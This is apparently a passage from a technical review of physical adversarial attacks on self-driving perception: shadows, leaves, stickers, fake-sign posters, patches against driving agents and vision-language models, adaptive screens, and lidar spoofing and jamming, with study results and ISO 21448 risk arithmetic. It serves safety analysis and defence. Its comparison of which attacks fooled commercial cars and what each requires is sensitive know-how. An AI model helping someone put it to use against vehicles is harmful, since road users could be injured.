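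In other simulations, the cardboard was fixed in place so that the moving sun would bring the shadow into position at 8:30 each morning. In one of these, the classifier began reading a German 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h at 8:28:07. Two minutes later it began reading the sign as 20 km/h. Its readings became correct again at 8:30:52, so an engineer who inspected the sign at noon would find nothing wrong with it.

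Shadows occur naturally, but the attacker found this particular shape by searching. Whether such a shadow belongs with the emergency lights or the stickers depends on how many ordinary shadows would also fool the classifier. The attacker would be copying a common condition if one in ten did, but using an optimised pattern if only one in ten million did. The searches needed only about 91 and 127 queries on average for the two classifiers, which suggests that harmful shadows were not extremely rare. However, each search used earlier results to guide the next attempt, so the number of queries does not measure how often a random shadow would succeed.

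Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, similarly tested images of maple, oak and poplar leaves. They laid each leaf digitally over five signs at many positions, sizes and angles, and kept the placement that produced the most confident misreading. Ten of the 15 combinations of leaf and sign caused a small research classifier to misread the sign. All three leaves made it read a merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with at least 96% confidence, while only the maple leaf caused an error on the stop sign, and none did on the yield sign. These results are for the worst placement of each leaf, whereas the frequency of errors from natural leaves would depend on the share of all placements that cause one.

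Etim and Szefer stress that a leaf gives the attacker plausible deniability, since it could have come from a nearby tree. If the manufacturer's engineers record several failures caused by carefully placed leaves as natural events in their field data, they will overestimate how often leaves cause failures elsewhere and will not notice the attacker.

Timing can also make it hard to class a condition as natural or attacker-made. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) found that two commercial driver-assistance systems, from Tesla and Mobileye, treated images without depth as real objects even when the images appeared for only a few milliseconds. Pictures of people and road signs are common on buses and billboards, but they rarely appear for a fraction of a second in the middle of an advertisement, so a count of ordinary billboards would be a poor basis for estimating how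 often cars encounter such images.

*PHANTOM* (2025) describes pictures drawn in distorted perspective so that they look solid from one viewpoint, much like the painted children that some authorities use to slow drivers. In simulated driving, the illusion worked in all sunny and cloudy trials at 7 to 8 metres, and in at least half of the evening and night trials at 4 to 7 metres. According to the paper, texture-based patches degrade more when the light or weather changes. The illusion resembles a condition that already exists on roads, but the experimenters chose to place it where the car could no longer avoid a dangerous outcome.

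In all these cases engineers can place shadows and leaves at random to estimate the natural failure rate, then separately search for the worst shadow or leaf to find out what an attacker could do. A large difference between the results would mean that the natural rate is a poor guide to the attack.

### Why rarity gives little protection

A model that almost never fails under random disturbance can still be easy to attack. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every colour value in an image.

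A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The image corresponds to a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, and any change to the image moves that point. The classifier gives the wrong answer once the point crosses a boundary in this space. Suppose the boundary is flat, as it is for a linear model, and lies at distance d from the original image.

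Noise with standard deviation s moves the point in a random direction. Only the part of the movement that is perpendicular to the boundary can carry the point across it. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so this part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation s, however many dimensions the image has. An error happens when that number exceeds d. If errors occur with probability p, the distance must be

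d = −s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is negative for probabilities below one half, so the distance is positive.

The noise moves the image much further in total than it does perpendicular to the boundary. Its squared length is the sum of 150,528 squared random amounts, each averaging s², so its length is typically s√150,528, or about 388s. Nearly all of this movement is parallel to the boundary and brings the image no closer to an error. An attacker who knows which direction is perpendicular to the boundary can use the whole change to approach it.

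| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Typical noise length compared with that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3s | 167 times |
| 1 in a million | 4.8s | 82 times |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0s | 65 times |

Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion makes random failures ten million times rarer but moves the decision boundary only 2.6 times further from the original image. A camera that records 30 frames a second would have to run continuously for more than a year to produce a billion frames. A classifier that made only one error in that time would still have an error 65 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy frame. An attacker who spread the change evenly over the image would move each colour value by about 1.5% of the noise's standard deviation.

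The distance to the boundary grows slowly as random errors become rarer, because the tails of the normal distribution are thin. Moving the boundary slightly further away removes most of the remaining random errors, but an attacker needs only slightly more effort to cross it. The rarity of errors is therefore useful against random noise, which rarely moves an input far in any one direction, but provides hardly any protection against an attacker who can choose the direction.

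### Real networks and physical patches

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 (very small photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction for a linear model. The search can miss closer errors, so these distances are upper limits.

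Individual images varied more. In one ImageNet example, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The typical noise had length 31.4, and the formula predicted an error at distance 0.246 from the original photograph. The search found the poodle error at 0.189 and a different error at 0.024, more than a thousand times closer than the typical noisy copy. In a CIFAR-10 example, the nearest error found was about twice as far away as predicted.

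One network, adversarially trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, did not fit the pattern. It resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy on noisy digits was 78%, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. Better resistance to small attacks can therefore accompany worse resistance to noise when the decision boundary is far from flat.

A second result in the paper holds for any boundary shape. If a model makes errors on a proportion p of the noisy copies of an image, where p is less than one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. This is a theorem about Gaussian noise, so it holds for any network design. A flat boundary is the best case. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies and does not limit how far the original image can be from an error.

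It is less certain that the formula for Gaussian noise applies to road conditions. Fog and glare change large areas of an image together, whereas Gaussian noise changes each value independently, so engineers cannot put a failure rate from foggy test drives into the formula. The row for one in a billion is also an extrapolation, since the main experiments used an error rate of 1%. Random sampling and deliberate search still measure different things under natural conditions, so a low result from one does not imply a low result from the other.

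The formula gives no usable number for patches because it measures the total size of a change across the whole image, and a patch makes a large change in a small area. A patch's designer also has to deal with printing, distance, viewing angle and lighting, which the formula omits.

A simple linear calculation gives a rough idea of how much optimisation adds. Suppose a patch covers 50 by 50 pixels, or 7,500 colour values, and each value can move up or down by the same amount. In a random texture, the effects of these changes on the model's output mostly cancel, and what remains grows with the square root of the number of values. In an optimised pattern, every change pushes the output the same way, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of values. If all the values matter equally, the optimised pattern has about 87 times the effect of a typical random one. Real detectors are not linear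 over changes this large, so the factor of 87 is only an illustration, but it suggests that random textures should do much less harm than optimised patches of the same size, which can be tested.

### Random textures against optimised patches

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) compared optimised patches with random textures in tests of four planners, which are systems that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Each planner scores a fixed set of candidate paths and selects the highest-scoring one. The researchers optimised the patches to make the planners drive forward too aggressively, drift sideways or brake abruptly. They pasted each patch onto a nearby vehicle in recorded images, at half the height and width of the box around the vehicle, and did the same with the random textures as a control.

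They used a benchmark that simulates the chosen path and combines collisions, leaving the road, progress, comfort and other factors into one score. They counted an attack as successful if this score fell at all. The optimised patches succeeded against all four planners on one driving log, a recording of a single stretch of driving. Results were considerably weaker across all the logs they tested, about half of the benchmark's 136.

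| Planner | Collision rate on one log: no patch / random / optimised | Collision rate over all logs: no patch / random / optimised | Attack success rate (any fall in score) over all logs: random / optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7% / 25.0% / 33.3% | 1.3% / 2.2% / 13.6% | 45% / 69% |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3% / 8.3% / 25.0% | 9.3% / 9.2% / 10.7% | 55% / 61% |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.7% / 16.7% / 25.0% | 2.6% / 2.6% / 9.1% | 48% / 51% |
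| GTRS-Dense | 8.3% / 8.3% / 33.3% | 0.7% / 0.7% / 2.9% | 42% / 52% |

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that random textures caused no systematic degradation on the single log. They warn that the random texture's 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug is misleading, because the score fell by only 0.01% and the collision rate did not change.

They also write that the random texture left collision rates unchanged for all four planners, but in their own figures DiffusionDrive's rate rose from 16.7% to 25%, and the random texture had a 100% success rate there too. All the collision rates on this log are multiples of one twelfth, so the rise probably represents one extra collision in a dozen scenes, which is too little to distinguish an effect from chance. Over all logs, the random texture again raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate, from 1.3% to 2.2%, so this planner may be somewhat sensitive to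 arbitrary clutter. The optimised patch raised the rate to 13.6%.

Over all logs, random textures "succeeded" in 42% to 55% of cases, about what one would expect if an irrelevant change were equally likely to raise or lower the score. The optimised patches' success rates of 51% to 69% should therefore be compared with roughly half, not with zero. Against GTRS-Aug, the patches succeeded only slightly more often than random textures, although they more than tripled its collision rate. Collision rates are the better evidence, and they rose clearly for three planners and only slightly for GTRS-DP.

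These results do not show that a printed patch would cause crashes, because the researchers had full access to the planners, added the patches digitally, and optimised a separate patch for each log before testing it on the same log. The comparison with random textures still shows that optimisation made the difference, since both kinds of patch went through the same procedure at the same size and position.

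Random noise did not reliably remove the effects of an attack either. In a separate experiment, the researchers digitally changed each colour value in the front camera's image by at most 8 steps out of 255, then added Gaussian noise as a possible defence. The attack still lowered the score every time. With the noise, DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack fell from 44% to 34%, but GTRS-Dense's rose from 37% to 41%.

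### Natural tests as evidence about attacks

A failure in a natural test is strong evidence that an attack is possible, because an attacker can often reproduce the condition. It can also indicate a more general weakness. Ford and colleagues describe an ImageNet network that classified 57% of very noisy images correctly. After ordinary JPEG compression of the same images, its accuracy fell to 10%, as it might under an attack, although nobody had optimised the change and people could hardly see it.

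Testing with natural disturbances can also expose defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that later research had shown to be ineffective, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They recommend scepticism towards any defence that seems to stop attacks but does not help with natural disturbances.

Passing a test under natural conditions is much weaker evidence that a system can withstand an attacker. Zhong and colleagues retrained their two sign classifiers with a random shadow on every training image, which is roughly what a careful SOTIF team would do after discovering that shadows cause errors. The attacker then needed several times as many queries, but still found a harmful shadow for 59% of the US signs, down from 98%, and 74% of the German ones, down from 90%.

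Training a network to resist attacks can make it less accurate under some natural conditions. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 77% to 44% in the most severe fog, and from 86% to 55% in the most severe loss of contrast. A carmaker that used adversarial training to make its detector more resistant to stickers could make it worse in bad weather, and would have to repeat its tests under natural conditions after the change.

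## What attacks on driving perception have been shown to do

Researchers have produced triggering conditions on demand with stickers, posters, screens and lasers. Most of their experiments show only an output insufficiency, such as a missed sign, and many use research models that are not known to run in any car on sale. Fewer experiments test how the error affects the behaviour of a whole vehicle, and most of those use simulated vehicles.

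In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues hid stop signs from an object detector by putting printed stickers on them. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions road patterns resembling dirt that misled systems for keeping or changing lanes. Nassi and colleagues fooled two commercial driver-assistance systems with images that appeared for a split second.

### Hiding signs from commercial cars

Many of these attackers had full access to the model they attacked, which security researchers call white-box access. Outsiders don't have this access to the sign recognition in a car on sale, so an attacker has to optimise the pattern on another detector, called a surrogate, and hope that the car's model makes the same mistake. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, list six earlier studies that physically hid or faked a sign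 with stickers or posters. Only two of those studies tested a commercial vehicle, and each tested a single vehicle model.

Wang and colleagues reproduced three of the methods and tested them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose methods that had already worked on research models other than the surrogate. None of the original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. On the original models, the rebuilt attacks hid the sign 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

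The researchers optimised each attack on two surrogate models. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs; one car could recognise both. This made 30 combinations of attack pattern and sign function. A driver took each car past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it.

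| Method | Published rate of hiding signs from unfamiliar research models | Combinations that hid the sign from a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for unfamiliar research models. The published rates also poorly predicted which method would work. The method with the highest rate failed on all four cars tested, although it had earlier fooled an unnamed commercial car.

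Three runs are too few to prove that a particular car is immune to a particular pattern, since a pattern that hid the sign in half of all approaches would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. The overall result is much stronger, because chance could not plausibly explain 28 such sets of three failures. A person drove throughout, and the researchers recorded only what the car displayed, so the experiment followed the causal chain only as far as the output insufficiency.

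### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues found that the way cars store detected signs is one likely reason for the failures. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds in every run, and dropped it only after passing its position. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

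If a car stores a sign after detecting it once, an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to fool the car during the whole approach. Faking a sign takes only one false detection.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. Suppose a car can first detect a sign at distance d, travels at speed v, and needs time t to store a detection. The approach then contains m = d / (v × t) segments in which the car could store the sign. If the attack succeeds with probability x in each segment, the chance of success over the whole approach is

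hiding: xᵐ

faking: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

| Success in each segment | Hiding / faking with 2 segments | Hiding / faking with 5 segments |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% / 36% | 0.03% / 67% |
| 50% | 25% / 75% | 3% / 97% |
| 80% | 64% / 96% | 33% / over 99.9% |

If an approach has five segments, an attack that succeeds half the time in each would hide a sign in about 3% of approaches, because it must succeed in all five, and fake one in about 97%, because a single success is enough. Researchers usually report the average over all video frames, which would be 50% in both cases.

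The full version of the formula allows the success rate to vary with distance. Wang and colleagues applied it to printed attacks they filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. With white-box access, Eykholt's method hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames, but the estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%. The corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1% for Zhao's method, and 47.5% and 5.2% for Jia's.

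The formula can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Zhao and colleagues had designed one pattern to hide a stop sign and another to fake one. With white-box access, the hiding pattern's success rate per frame was about three times that of the faking pattern, but the estimated success rate over a whole approach was 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. Against models the attacker had not seen, the estimates for a whole approach were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

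These estimates treat success in one segment as independent of success in the next. A pattern that fools a model at 25 metres will often fool it at 20 metres too, which would make hiding easier and faking harder than the formula predicts. The car that Wang and colleagues defeated may be an example. It had a sign memory, yet two of the patterns kept the stop sign hidden for the entire approach in all three trials.

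The test speed of 5 mph also matters, because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. A car that remembers earlier detections therefore had many more chances to detect the sign on the car park roof than it would have on a road, so the test may understate how well the stickers would work in traffic.

Memory cannot explain all the failures, however, because all six patterns also failed on a car that showed no memory for stop signs. The simplest explanation is that patterns optimised on public detectors did not fool that car's model.

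A sign memory is useful under natural triggering conditions. If a lorry blocks the view of a stop sign for two seconds, the system retains its earlier detection of the sign. It also retains false detections, so in a SOTIF analysis the memory reduces the risk from missed signs but increases the risk from signs that do not exist.

### Faking signs with a poster

Ma, Wang and colleagues later tried the easier of the two attacks in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that a detector identifies as traffic signs. The attacker does not have to touch a real sign, since the picture could be on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt.

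Ma and colleagues printed their fake signs as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors in sunshine, under cloud and at night, at several angles and from up to 30 metres. Research detectors detected them as the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. A fake 5 km/h speed limit sign worked in at least 96% of frames in each lighting condition. A fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The stop sign had been optimised on one detector but also worked on six others, with rates between 64% and 100% in sunshine.

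Ma and colleagues then drove two commercial cars from different brands past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, with the poster either ahead of the car or to one side. Someone in the back seat watched the displays. Before each new pass, the team moved the car away and checked that its sign memory was clear, so that they would not count one success twice. The cars showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of passes.

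The contrast with the 6.67% for hiding signs is what one would expect from sign memory, but the studies also differ in their methods, signs and cars, so memory may explain only part of it. As in the tests by Wang and colleagues, the result is a wrong symbol on a display. Neither study reports how a car that automatically obeys such signs would have behaved.

Ma and colleagues started a simulated car from ten random positions and counted how often it stopped for a fake stop sign. It stopped every time for the new picture and never for three older ones. The car recognised the older pictures only at short range, too late to affect the driving decision. One late detection can be enough to display a symbol on a dashboard, but it did not make the simulated car stop. Needless stopping is hazardous, though the simulation did not extend to a collision.

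The posters were less discreet than their design suggests. Of 121 survey participants, 21% thought the picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. Passers-by might therefore find such a poster odd, but few would realise that a car detects it as a stop sign.

### Attacks on complete driving systems

A driving system can ignore or correct a wrong output from its perception model. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested how often this happens in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. They attacked three agents that other teams had submitted to a public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard, without changing the agents' code. An agent is a complete program that receives sensor data and controls the simulated car.

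Wong and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the parameters of the agent's vision model but no access to the rest of the agent. They drove each agent through a chosen location to collect images, optimised a patch for that location, and inserted the patch into the simulated scene. Some patches were meant to stop the car and others to steer it out of its lane. The tests covered several driving scenarios, locations and lighting conditions.

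Patches meant to make the car stop often worked across agents, but patches meant to steer it often misled the model without making the car turn. Two of the agents, NEAT and TCP, plan a series of points for the car to follow. If those points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, the agent ignores them and steers towards the target. The controller that converts the planned path into steering and throttle commands can also weaken a patch's effect.

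The difference probably arises because a stopping patch only has to shrink the planned path to almost nothing. The rule that compares the path with the GPS route guards against a wrong direction, so it has little to correct when the car stays where it is. Such rules can prevent an output insufficiency from leading to hazardous behaviour, but only for errors their designers anticipated. In related tests of planners, Bouzidi and colleagues found that a patch could often lower the driving score without causing a collision.

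Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and describe in words the scene and the appropriate action. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three such research models in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and the advertising panel of a bus shelter carries a one-square-metre patch. In the other, a car travels at 85 km/h on a motorway with a concrete barrier on the right, and a roadside billboard carries a larger patch.

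The patch at the crossing was meant to make the model recommend accelerating, and the patch on the motorway was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards the barrier. The success rate is the share of frames in which the model gave the dangerous recommendation.

| Model | Crossing | Motorway | Both | Inappropriate recommendations without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
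| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

The errors lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average. At one frame every half second, the wrong advice persisted for about three to four seconds, in which a car at 85 km/h travels 70 to 90 metres. A filter that ignores isolated errors would not remove a failure of that length. The table counts recommendations and does not show how often a car would have hit the pedestrian or the barrier. The results of Wong and colleagues suggest that the two rates could differ considerably.

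Sun and colleagues designed an attack that adapts to the victim car's response, which a printed patch cannot do. A vehicle with a screen on its back drives in front of the victim, and a rear-facing camera records how the victim responds. If the victim is not turning sharply enough, the system switches to a picture that should produce a sharper turn. The researchers prepared the pictures in advance and optimised them to work in varied weather and light.

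The aim was to take the victim to a destination the attacker chose. In CARLA, this succeeded on 34 of 39 pairs of original and altered routes (87%). Sun and colleagues attacked two driving agents with high success, and also tried the method on a DonkeyCar, a small model vehicle. Wong and colleagues had also tested one of the agents, TCP. Continuous correction may be one reason the lead vehicle could redirect an agent whose rules often overruled a fixed steering patch, but the two studies also optimised their patches differently.

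This attack is hard to fit into the causal chain. The attacked vehicle stops at red lights and keeps to its lane, so analysing each manoeuvre would reveal nothing hazardous, but the passenger is in danger if they arrive somewhere unsafe. A team that looks only for needless braking, missed signs and collisions would not list this outcome as a hazard.

### False signals to lidars

Attackers can make a lidar miss real objects or detect ones that aren't there. An injection attack adds false points, for instance in the shape of a car, to the point cloud the sensor builds from returning light. A removal attack displaces or drowns out a real object's points.

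Until recently, nearly all the evidence on lidar spoofing came from one older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues compared nine lidars from two generations. They could place more than 6,000 false points in the VLP-16's view, compared with about 200 in earlier attacks. It takes around 2,000 points to convincingly imitate a car directly ahead, so an attacker can now imitate one in full, without relying on a weakness in the detection software.

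Newer lidars have features that manufacturers added to stop them from interfering with lidars on other cars. Some vary the time between pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict when to send a false echo. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the false point by 1.5 metres. Other lidars use pulse fingerprinting, which means they send pulses in pairs with a particular gap and reject light without that gap.

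| Lidar | Protection | False points injected |
|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 |
| VLP-32c | None | 9,711 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 |
| RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 |

The number of points alone does not show whether an attacker can control their shape. Random timing scattered the points on the Livox Horizon with a standard deviation of 26 metres, so the attacker could fill its view with noise but not arrange the points into the shape of a car. The attacker could choose the shape on only one of these seven sensors, the VLP-16.

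The researchers added the measured errors to recorded lidar data to test whether detection software would still report a car. For most detectors, random timing cut the success rate of a fake car from at least 88% to at most 34%. Fingerprinting at the level of the XT32 reduced it by only 3% on average. The training data also made a large difference. Random timing reduced the success rate by 88.6% for a detector trained on data from Baidu's Apollo project, but had no effect on the same design trained on the public nuScenes dataset. That version could report a vehicle from as few as ten points, which might help it detect distant cars but also makes it easy to deceive.

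Removal attacks are harder to stop. The simplest kind floods the sensor with rapid pulses, so the attacker need not know when the lidar will fire. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues took this attack from the laboratory to a private test road in a follow-up presented in 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Earlier attempts had involved targets moving at 5 km/h at most. The team built a roadside device that finds an approaching lidar with an infrared camera, follows it with a motor and fires at it from up to 110 metres away.

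A person drove the test car at speeds of up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing two metres beside the lane, four times at each speed. The researchers attacked two newer lidars, the Livox Horizon, which has random timing, and the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. They jammed the Horizon with the simple flooding attack. That attack mostly fails against fingerprinting, so for the AT128 they developed a version that uses knowledge of the sensor's scan timing. The table compares how often the software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h with and without an attack.

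| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: missed without attack / under attack | Hesai AT128: missed without attack / under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% / 100% | 30% / 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% / 100% | 47% / 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% / 96% | 51% / 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% / 85% | 50% / 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% / 85% | 68% / 27% |

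The attack clearly worked on the Livox Horizon, hiding the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h before allowing for reaction time. It worked just as clearly on the AT128 beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, however, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% "success rate" at that distance is not evidence that the attack had any effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success rate at close range mainly to their device sometimes failing to detect the lidar's laser, which it needs for timing.

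A separate test showed the effects of an attack furthest along, in the behaviour of a small self-driving vehicle running the open-source software Autoware with a VLP-32c lidar. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car. Under the flooding attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it. In another run, false points in the shape of a wall stopped the vehicle and kept it stationary for as long as the attack continued. The attacks therefore caused hazardous behaviour in a physical vehicle, including one collision. However, the vehicle hit the inflatable car at only 5 km/h, and the VLP-32c has none of the newer protections. No test in the study combined a speed of 60 km/h, a newer lidar and a self-driving vehicle.

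More recent work confirms that defences work less well against jamming than against point injection. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes injecting points to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, and notes that random timing can defend against this effectively. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* that none of the manufacturers' built-in countermeasures stopped jamming effectively, so they developed their own defence. In October, *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) still described adaptive jamming as effective against lidars with timing fingerprints.

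*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used electromagnetic interference to disturb a lidar's receiving circuit, its internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer its beam. Protection against false laser pulses does not cover this kind of attack, and a carmaker that treated lidar spoofing only as a problem of unwanted light would overlook it.

### What each attack requires

The attacks differ greatly in what a person would have to know, own and do.

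| Attack | Knowledge used | Equipment and access | Duration | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers that hide a sign | A public detector as surrogate | Prints, and access to the sign | Until someone removes them | Every passing car whose model they fool |
| Poster that imitates a sign | A public detector as surrogate | A print in any visible place | Until someone removes it | Every passing car whose model it fools |
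| Patch against a driving agent | Full parameters of the vision model | Images of the location, and a print there | Until someone removes it | Cars with that model or a similar one |
| Billboard against a vision-language model | Thousands of answers from the model | An advertising panel | As long as the panel shows it | Cars with that model or a similar one |
| Screen on a lead vehicle | The model's parameters, or a similar model | A vehicle with a screen, cameras and a prepared set of pictures | As long as it stays in front | The car behind |
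| Lidar jamming | Little for simple flooding; scan timing for fingerprinted sensors | A laser, a tracking device and a clear view of the sensor | While the device is operating | The car it is aimed at |

Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues fooled commercial cars with patterns they had optimised on public detectors, so an attacker does not necessarily need to know the car's own model. The average success rate of 6.67% for hiding signs applies to an attacker who picks a pattern without testing it first. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented their cars, and an attacker could also rent one, try several patterns in private and use only the one that works. For that attacker, the more relevant result is that one of the five sign functions failed every time with the right pattern.

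Fernandez and colleagues attacked vision-language models without access to their parameters, but optimising a patch took about 6,000 queries, in which they showed a model an image and read its answer. This is easy with a model anyone can download. A carmaker has no reason to offer query access to the model in its vehicles, so an attacker would need a copy of that model or a patch that transfers from a similar one.

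Printing a pattern costs little, and a small group can do the computation. Ma and colleagues produced all their posters on a single data-centre graphics processor. The roadside laser is far more demanding. Sato and colleagues describe their system as costly, and it needs a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. It also required expertise in optics and electronics, although later attackers need less of it now that a working design has been published.

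A pattern on a sign or billboard keeps working after the attacker has left, and every passing car is exposed to it. Cars can respond differently, however. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a pattern that defeated one car's stop sign recognition every time had no effect on another car's. Cars of the same model with the same software should respond much more alike, so a pattern that fools one is likely to fool others at the same spot. Darkness can weaken the effect, as it did for the fake stop sign.

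The lead vehicle and the laser must be at the scene of each attack, which limits how many cars one attacker can reach and increases the risk of being caught. But the attacker can choose the victim. For example, someone with a laser can let a hundred cars pass and jam the lidar of the next one when a pedestrian steps into the road.

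## Why likelihood estimates fail when the trigger is chosen

Someone who jams a lidar just as a pedestrian steps into the road decides both when the trigger occurs and who is in danger. SOTIF engineers normally estimate the likelihood of both from driving data, then use the estimates to work out how long a car must drive without hazardous behaviour before they can call it safe enough. Annex C of ISO 21448 gives an example of this calculation, but it is not compulsory, and Putze and colleagues point out that the standard's binding clauses on risk do not require anyone to quantify it. However, all of ISO's example acceptance criteria are quantitative, and an engineer who adopts one needs a number for each step that leads to harm.

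### From accepted harm to test hours

The annex starts from the accepted rate of a particular harm and splits it into four factors:

accepted rate of harm = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

R is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that someone is in a position to be hurt, that nobody then prevents the harm, and that the harm reaches the severity being assessed. Engineers set the accepted rate of harm, take the three probabilities from field data and solve for R.

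Suppose the criterion allows at most one severe injury from running stop signs in 100 million hours. When a car runs a stop sign, someone is crossing its path in 1% of cases. The people involved fail to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 10% of the collisions cause a severe injury. Running a stop sign therefore causes a severe injury one time in 10,000, so the car may run a stop sign at most once in 10,000 hours. These figures are illustrative.

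The engineers now need a validation target, a number of test hours that would support this rate. If hazardous behaviour follows a Poisson distribution, a car with a true rate of R has a probability of e^(−R × T) of driving T hours without a single event. The engineers make T long enough that a car at or above the limit would have only a small chance, 1 − a, of passing by luck:

T = −ln(1 − a) / R

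With confidence a = 95% and a rate of one in 10,000 hours, T is about 30,000 hours. If the car runs even one stop sign in that time, it fails. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the engineers can't then extend the test, because that would give an unacceptable car another chance to pass by luck. ISO's example uses a confidence of 67%, which would reduce the test to about 11,000 hours, while 99% would require about 46,000.

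Testing the rate of severe injury directly would take about 300 million hours. The three probabilities make the test 10,000 times shorter, so the safety claim depends on them at least as much as on the test driving.

Putze and colleagues find three flaws in ISO's formula. The probability of a severe outcome should depend on the behaviour and the situation as well as on the loss of control. The formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. It also takes the three probabilities as known from field data, as if they were the same for every driving system. Their own version starts with the trigger and adds up the contributions of all known combinations of trigger, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event:

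P(harm) ≤ sum of P(trigger) × P(behaviour | trigger) × P(event | behaviour, trigger) × P(harm | event, behaviour, trigger)

The vertical bar means "given". This version is more useful for studying attacks because it represents the trigger separately, whereas ISO's formula includes it in R. The sum has a term for every trigger, so an engineer who leaves stickers out is in effect giving them a probability of zero.

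### What the Poisson model takes for granted

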